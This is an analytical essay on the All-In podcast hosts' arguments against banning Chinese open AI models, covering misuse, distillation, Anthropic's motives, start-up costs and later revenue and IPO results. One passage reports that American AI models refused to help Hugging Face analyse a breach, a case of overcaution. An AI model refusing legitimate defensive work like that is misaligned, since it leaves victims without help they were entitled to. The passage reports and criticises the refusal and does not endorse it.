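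A ban in the United States would stop law-abiding American companies from using the models, but it would do much less to stop attackers, who could download the weights from a server abroad or use copies they already have. Nor would it have protected a bank in Seoul. The Entity List might be weaker still, since Z.ai is already on it and Americans have kept using its models.

One of those users was the model-sharing site Hugging Face. After a breach, it used GLM-5.2 to analyse what had happened because American models had refused to help. A request to study an attack can look much like a request to carry one out, so guardrails that block attackers will sometimes block victims too. Victims can also run an open model on their own machines, which lets them examine the evidence without sending it to another company. A ban would have denied Hugging Face this tool without removing whatever tools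 the attacker had.

This is a good argument against a ban, but a weaker one for releasing everything. Hugging Face needed a capable model that would cooperate, and an American company could have supplied one after checking who was asking, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do for their best hacking models. However, a small company in the middle of a breach may not have time to register, and the AI companies would decide who qualifies. Calacanis would presumably dislike giving them that power, given his objection to Altman controlling AI.

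The timing of releases is harder to reconcile with his views. While open models are several months behind, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before everyone has a tool that can exploit them. Z.ai's two-week delay had a similar purpose on a much smaller scale. Calacanis expects open models to match closed ones and welcomes this because it would make AI cheap, but defenders would then get each new model on the same day as attackers. That might be enough for a large technology company that can fix its software within hours, but a hospital or a small bank may take months.

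Banning only Chinese models would not solve the misuse problem either, because any sufficiently capable open model carries the same risk, including American ones. Chinese models are at the centre of the dispute partly because most of the best open models are Chinese. A ban does more to address worries about where a model comes from, such as dependence on China or hidden flaws in a model that runs inside an American company.

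As an alternative, an article at Just Security proposes that the United States admit Chinese models to its market only after a safety assessment, and withdraw them if later tests find a flaw. China already screens models before companies can offer them to its public, so it would have trouble calling the demand unfair. That might partly answer Calacanis's question about Xi. The proposal would give businesses some assurance about the models they use, but withdrawing a model would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

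## How does his view differ from his co-hosts' views?

Calacanis's three co-hosts all argued against banning Chinese open models when *All-In* discussed Kimi K3 on 24 July 2026. Calacanis talked mostly about business, and thought start-ups were abandoning closed models and that Anthropic and OpenAI would suffer as a result. Sacks also wanted to protect open models, but he expected the closed ones to keep making money.

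### How the co-hosts' positions changed

Sacks's tone changed the most. In January 2025, as the White House's new AI adviser, he told All-In that he would not take sides between open and closed models, and he called some of the enthusiasm for DeepSeek naive. By that autumn he was a "big fan" of open source. In All-In Podcast's *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*, he described it as a check on big technology companies. He was worried that the leading open models were all Chinese, and he asked whether one running on critical infrastructure might contain a hidden flaw. In July 2026 he said that action against open source would be a "tragic mistake".

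His position changed less than these remarks suggest. In January 2025 the hosts were discussing which kind of model would win, and in July 2026 they were discussing whether the government should ban one kind. Declining to pick a winner in the first discussion is consistent with opposing a ban in the second.

Calacanis changed his mind about distillation. In January 2025 he distinguished an innocent kind from one that broke OpenAI's terms. In July 2026 he called distillation "simply an industry standard practice", according to StreetSignal in *Run, Don't Walk*, an investment newsletter that quoted the episode's speakers by name.

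Palihapitiya used to sympathise with the closed companies. In January 2025 he said a start-up like OpenAI celebrates its rising usage, then learns that some of it came from a rival trying to undercut it. But he warned against making customers prove their identity, which he said would slow innovation. In July 2026 he no longer sounded sympathetic, and he recommended such checks to Anthropic, saying that a company that really cared about distillation would "implement KYC", the identity checks that banks carry out. The two remarks are compatible if he objected only to checks imposed by the government, and he did mention the Biden administration in 2025.

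By then Chamath Palihapitiya had financial reasons to favour open models. In autumn 2025 he said on the All-In Podcast that his software company, 8090, had moved much of its work to Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, because it performed better and cost far less than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Groq, a chip company he had backed, hosted the model, so he also stood to profit as an investor.

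Friedberg's view changed the least. In January 2025 he compared AI to electricity, which made more money for the businesses that used it than for the companies that generated it. He made a similar argument about open software in July 2026.

### The arguments against a ban

Sacks argued that the government can't punish American developers for what a Chinese company did. If Moonshot broke Anthropic's terms, the developers who later downloaded Kimi K3 had no part in it. This is a good argument under contract law, since a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. It would be weaker if a court decided that the weights contained stolen property, because an innocent buyer of stolen goods often has to give them back. Sacks also wrongly called the models contributions to the "public domain"; the companies that made them publish the weights under licences.

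His argument about American models built from Chinese ones was stronger. He said that "Thinky", apparently the American start-up Thinking Machines, had used Kimi K2.5 to train its own model, and he asked what a model derived from Kimi would be if the government treats Kimi as stolen. A broad ban could force American developers to discard their own work, and the government would need those developers if it wanted an American alternative.

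Sacks went too far when he said that banning open models would mean losing the AI race, "guaranteed". In autumn 2025 he had said America was ahead in closed models, chip design, chip manufacturing and data centres, and behind only in open models. A ban might slow American companies that use AI, but it would leave those advantages in place.

Palihapitiya argued that American companies would have to buy expensive closed models while their foreign competitors used cheap open ones, and he predicted that this would "tank the stock market". Calacanis summed this up as a "token tax" that would fund a government-enforced duopoly. He introduced the summary with "what it sounds like is you're saying", so he was paraphrasing as moderator and may not have been giving his own view.

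Palihapitiya said the cost of AI in America would be "orders of magnitude" higher than abroad. Calacanis had introduced Kimi K3 as about 50% cheaper than comparable American models, so replacing it with one of them would about double the price. If a company spends 2% of its budget on AI, doubling the price raises its total costs by 2%. The higher price would hurt a software start-up that spends much more of its budget on AI, but it is unlikely to bring down the stock market. Some of the largest listed companies might even gain, because Amazon and Google both hold stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

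Friedberg argued that a ban would conflict with free speech and would be hard to enforce once people had downloaded the software. The first point has some legal basis, because an American appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code can be protected speech. But a court might treat model weights differently, since programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while weights are billions of numbers that nobody wrote or can read. The government could also avoid much of the problem by regulating companies that sell access to the models rather than private downloads.

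He also said that open software had spread the benefits of the internet widely, and that open models could do the same for AI. The comparison holds for users, who get something valuable without paying its maker. It is weaker for the makers, because thousands of volunteers can share the work of writing a free operating system but not the cost of a large training run.

Video Highlight's automatic summary of the episode, *The Fight Over Open Source AI, Anthropic's $1.5B Payout, NYC Socialists*, includes an argument against Friedberg's optimism but doesn't identify the speaker. The argument is that if AI makes knowledge work cheap everywhere, America loses its main economic advantage while China keeps its factories.

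None of these arguments deals with misuse. Friedberg had come closer to addressing it in autumn 2025, when he said laws should punish people who cause harm with AI rather than let officials inspect models in advance. Calacanis responded with the case of a model built so carelessly that people could use it for cyberattacks, but he was thinking aloud and reached no conclusion. Friedberg's approach is hard to apply to open models because the attacker may be anonymous and the developer may be in Beijing.

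### Is Anthropic seeking protection?

Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. He compared the company to a basketball player who falls over dramatically to make the referee call a foul. He said that if Anthropic mainly wanted to stop distillation, it would try to keep Chinese companies away from American models, not Americans away from Chinese ones. He also called Anthropic hypocritical because it trains on other people's work but objects when others train on its own.

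The last point is close to what Calacanis had said about OpenAI eighteen months earlier. It had more support this time, because a judge had just approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Palihapitiya said Anthropic had "distilled from all of these publishers" and simply paid a fine. Like Calacanis in 2025, he conflated pirating books with breaking a service's terms. A company that has pirated books can still be a victim when someone else breaks its terms.

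In a post called *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate way to train models and notes that AI developers use it on their own models. It objects to competitors who extract Claude's abilities in bulk through fraudulent accounts. It also argues that publishing the resulting weights increases the danger, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. Its call for AI companies, cloud providers and policymakers to respond together is vague enough that Sacks could read it as a request to ban Americans from using open models, though Anthropic doesn't ask for that.

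Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China, which is part of what Sacks said it would do if it were sincere. But that restriction is hard to enforce. The *All-In* hosts themselves discussed how students open accounts that end up for sale on the dark web. Palihapitiya's suggestion of identity checks is more useful, and he admitted that they would cost Anthropic some revenue.

Anthropic's prospectus gives a mixed picture of what the company wants from governments. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns investors that tighter rules in the West could help competitors in less regulated countries, and that restrictions on serving customers linked to China could shrink its market. Those are reasons for Anthropic to fear regulation, but companies list all sorts of risks in a prospectus, so the warnings don't show what it lobbies for. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz,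 2026) interprets the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow frontier model development unless the whole industry does. Sacks could call that an attempt to restrain rivals, but a company that sincerely believed slowing down alone would achieve nothing would say the same thing.

A ban would benefit Anthropic, so Sacks is right about the motive. But in the remarks StreetSignal quotes, he gives no example of Anthropic asking for a ban. Sacks also had a stake in the argument, since he had been the administration's AI adviser and a ban would have gone against the policy he was defending.

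### Are start-ups leaving closed models?

Calacanis said the start-ups he works with "are all moving off" closed models because many jobs don't need the latest model. He thought open models had caught up for 95% of jobs. He expected Anthropic and OpenAI to suffer "massive margin compression", keeping much less of each dollar of sales, and to be trapped by their heavy spending. He saw a "non-zero chance" that this would derail or at least slow their plans to go public.

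Palihapitiya mostly agreed. He said models were losing their advantage faster than anyone had expected, and called it a "mathematical mistake" to value the companies as if they would still earn large profits in the distant future. Sacks thought both open and closed models would be "big winners". He pointed out that Anthropic's revenue run rate (current sales projected over a full year) had risen from $10 billion to over $70 billion in 2026.

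Calacanis is well placed to notice what start-ups are doing. In autumn 2025 he had said only that many were testing DeepSeek's models and some were using them, so his July remark suggests that he had seen a change. According to Video Highlight, the links for the episode included a report that nearly 200 Silicon Valley start-ups had urged Trump not to ban Chinese models, so interest in these models was not limited to his own companies. But young companies with little money have more reason than most to switch. His example of ElevenLabs was also weak. He named it as a customer that had moved to open models or built its own, but it makes synthetic voices and has long trained its own models for that.

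Calacanis gains if he is right, partly because cheap AI cuts his start-ups' costs. In autumn 2025 he also said he was a partner in a crypto fund that was buying TAO, the token of Bittensor, a network that spreads AI computing across many people's machines. That investment would benefit if work moved away from the large closed providers.

### What a start-up could save

Switching was tempting because DeepSeek's new model was much cheaper than Claude. According to the prices Calacanis read out in autumn 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million input tokens (the text a model reads) and $0.42 per million output tokens (the text it writes), while Claude cost $3 and $15. At those prices, a start-up running 50,000 jobs a month, each reading 80,000 tokens and writing 20,000, would pay $1,540 a month for DeepSeek or $27,000 for Claude.

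| Monthly use | DeepSeek | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion input tokens | $1,120 | $12,000 |
| 1 billion output tokens | $420 | $15,000 |
| Total | $1,540 | $27,000 |

The start-up would save about $25,000 a month. Those prices are now a year old, and Calacanis described a much narrower gap in July 2026. If the open model costs half as much as the closed one, the start-up would save $13,500 on a $27,000 bill.

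DeepSeek's price doesn't include several costs of switching to its model. The price is for DeepSeek's own service, and a start-up that wants to keep its data in America has to pay an American host or run its own servers. It also needs engineers to make the switch. Palihapitiya said on the All-In Podcast that moving from one model to another took his company weeks or months because his staff had adjusted their instructions to suit each model.

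Quality could matter more than either. If the cheaper model fails on an extra 2% of jobs, that is 1,000 more failures a month. If each takes $25 of an employee's time to fix, they cost $25,000 a month, which cancels nearly the whole saving at 2025 prices. At the narrower 2026 price gap, an extra failure rate of a little over 1% would do the same.

The start-up may do best to use both models. If Calacanis is right about 95% of jobs, it can send those to DeepSeek and the hardest 5% to Claude, for about $2,800 a month at the 2025 prices. This assumes that the start-up can tell in advance which jobs are hard, and that hard jobs use no more tokens than easy ones. Anthropic would then earn $1,350 a month from a customer that used to pay $27,000. If most customers did this, Calacanis's forecast would come true even if no customer stopped using Claude.

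### What happened next

So far, Anthropic's sales don't look like that. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier and more than in the whole first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic also reported that more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months, over twelve times as many as a year earlier. OpenAI's annualized revenue also rose by more than 20% in July, the month Kimi K3 came out, and had passed $40 billion by mid-August, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元！潜在IPO前夕再获强劲增长动能* (2026).

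Sacks was therefore right about the scale of Anthropic's growth, though his figure may have been slightly high. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. If the run rate had already passed $70 billion in July, sales would have had to stop growing for the rest of the quarter, unless the two figures are based on different definitions of revenue.

Calacanis could still be right about start-ups. A company that runs an open model on its own servers pays no model developer, so its usage doesn't appear in any developer's revenue. The *All-In* hosts called this usage "dark tokens". Open models could be taking a growing share of the work while closed companies also grow, because the total amount of work is increasing so quickly. His 95% figure is harder to assess, since he gave no source for it and it depends on which jobs he was counting. Open models are still months behind in the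 British and American tests of hacking ability, but few start-ups need a model for hacking. If customers pay the most for the hardest 5% of jobs, Anthropic can do very well without the rest.

There were some signs of the pressure he predicted. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's growth had slowed amid competition from OpenAI and from cheaper models, many of them Chinese, and OpenAI had cut some prices by August. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, about 3% of its revenue. But the company attributed the loss to the higher cost of short-term computing capacity, which is a different problem from customers refusing to pay. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year and expected growth to pick up again.

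The trap Calacanis described is still possible. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, or roughly thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. About $70 billion of that is due before September 2027. Anthropic would owe the money even if competition forced its prices down sharply.

Investors were willing to take that risk. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest share offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company priced the shares at $83, above its expected range of $70 to $78, and that they closed 17% higher on the first day. Open models did not derail the offering. No single result could disprove a prediction as weak as a "non-zero chance", but anyone who took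 it as a warning would have been wrong about Anthropic.

OpenAI has not yet gone public. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reports that its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he expected the company to be ready in 2027. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) had reported on 29 June that the company was considering waiting until 2027 in the hope of a higher valuation. This may not be the delay Calacanis had in mind, because OpenAI was considering it before Moonshot released Kimi K3 and before he made his forecast.
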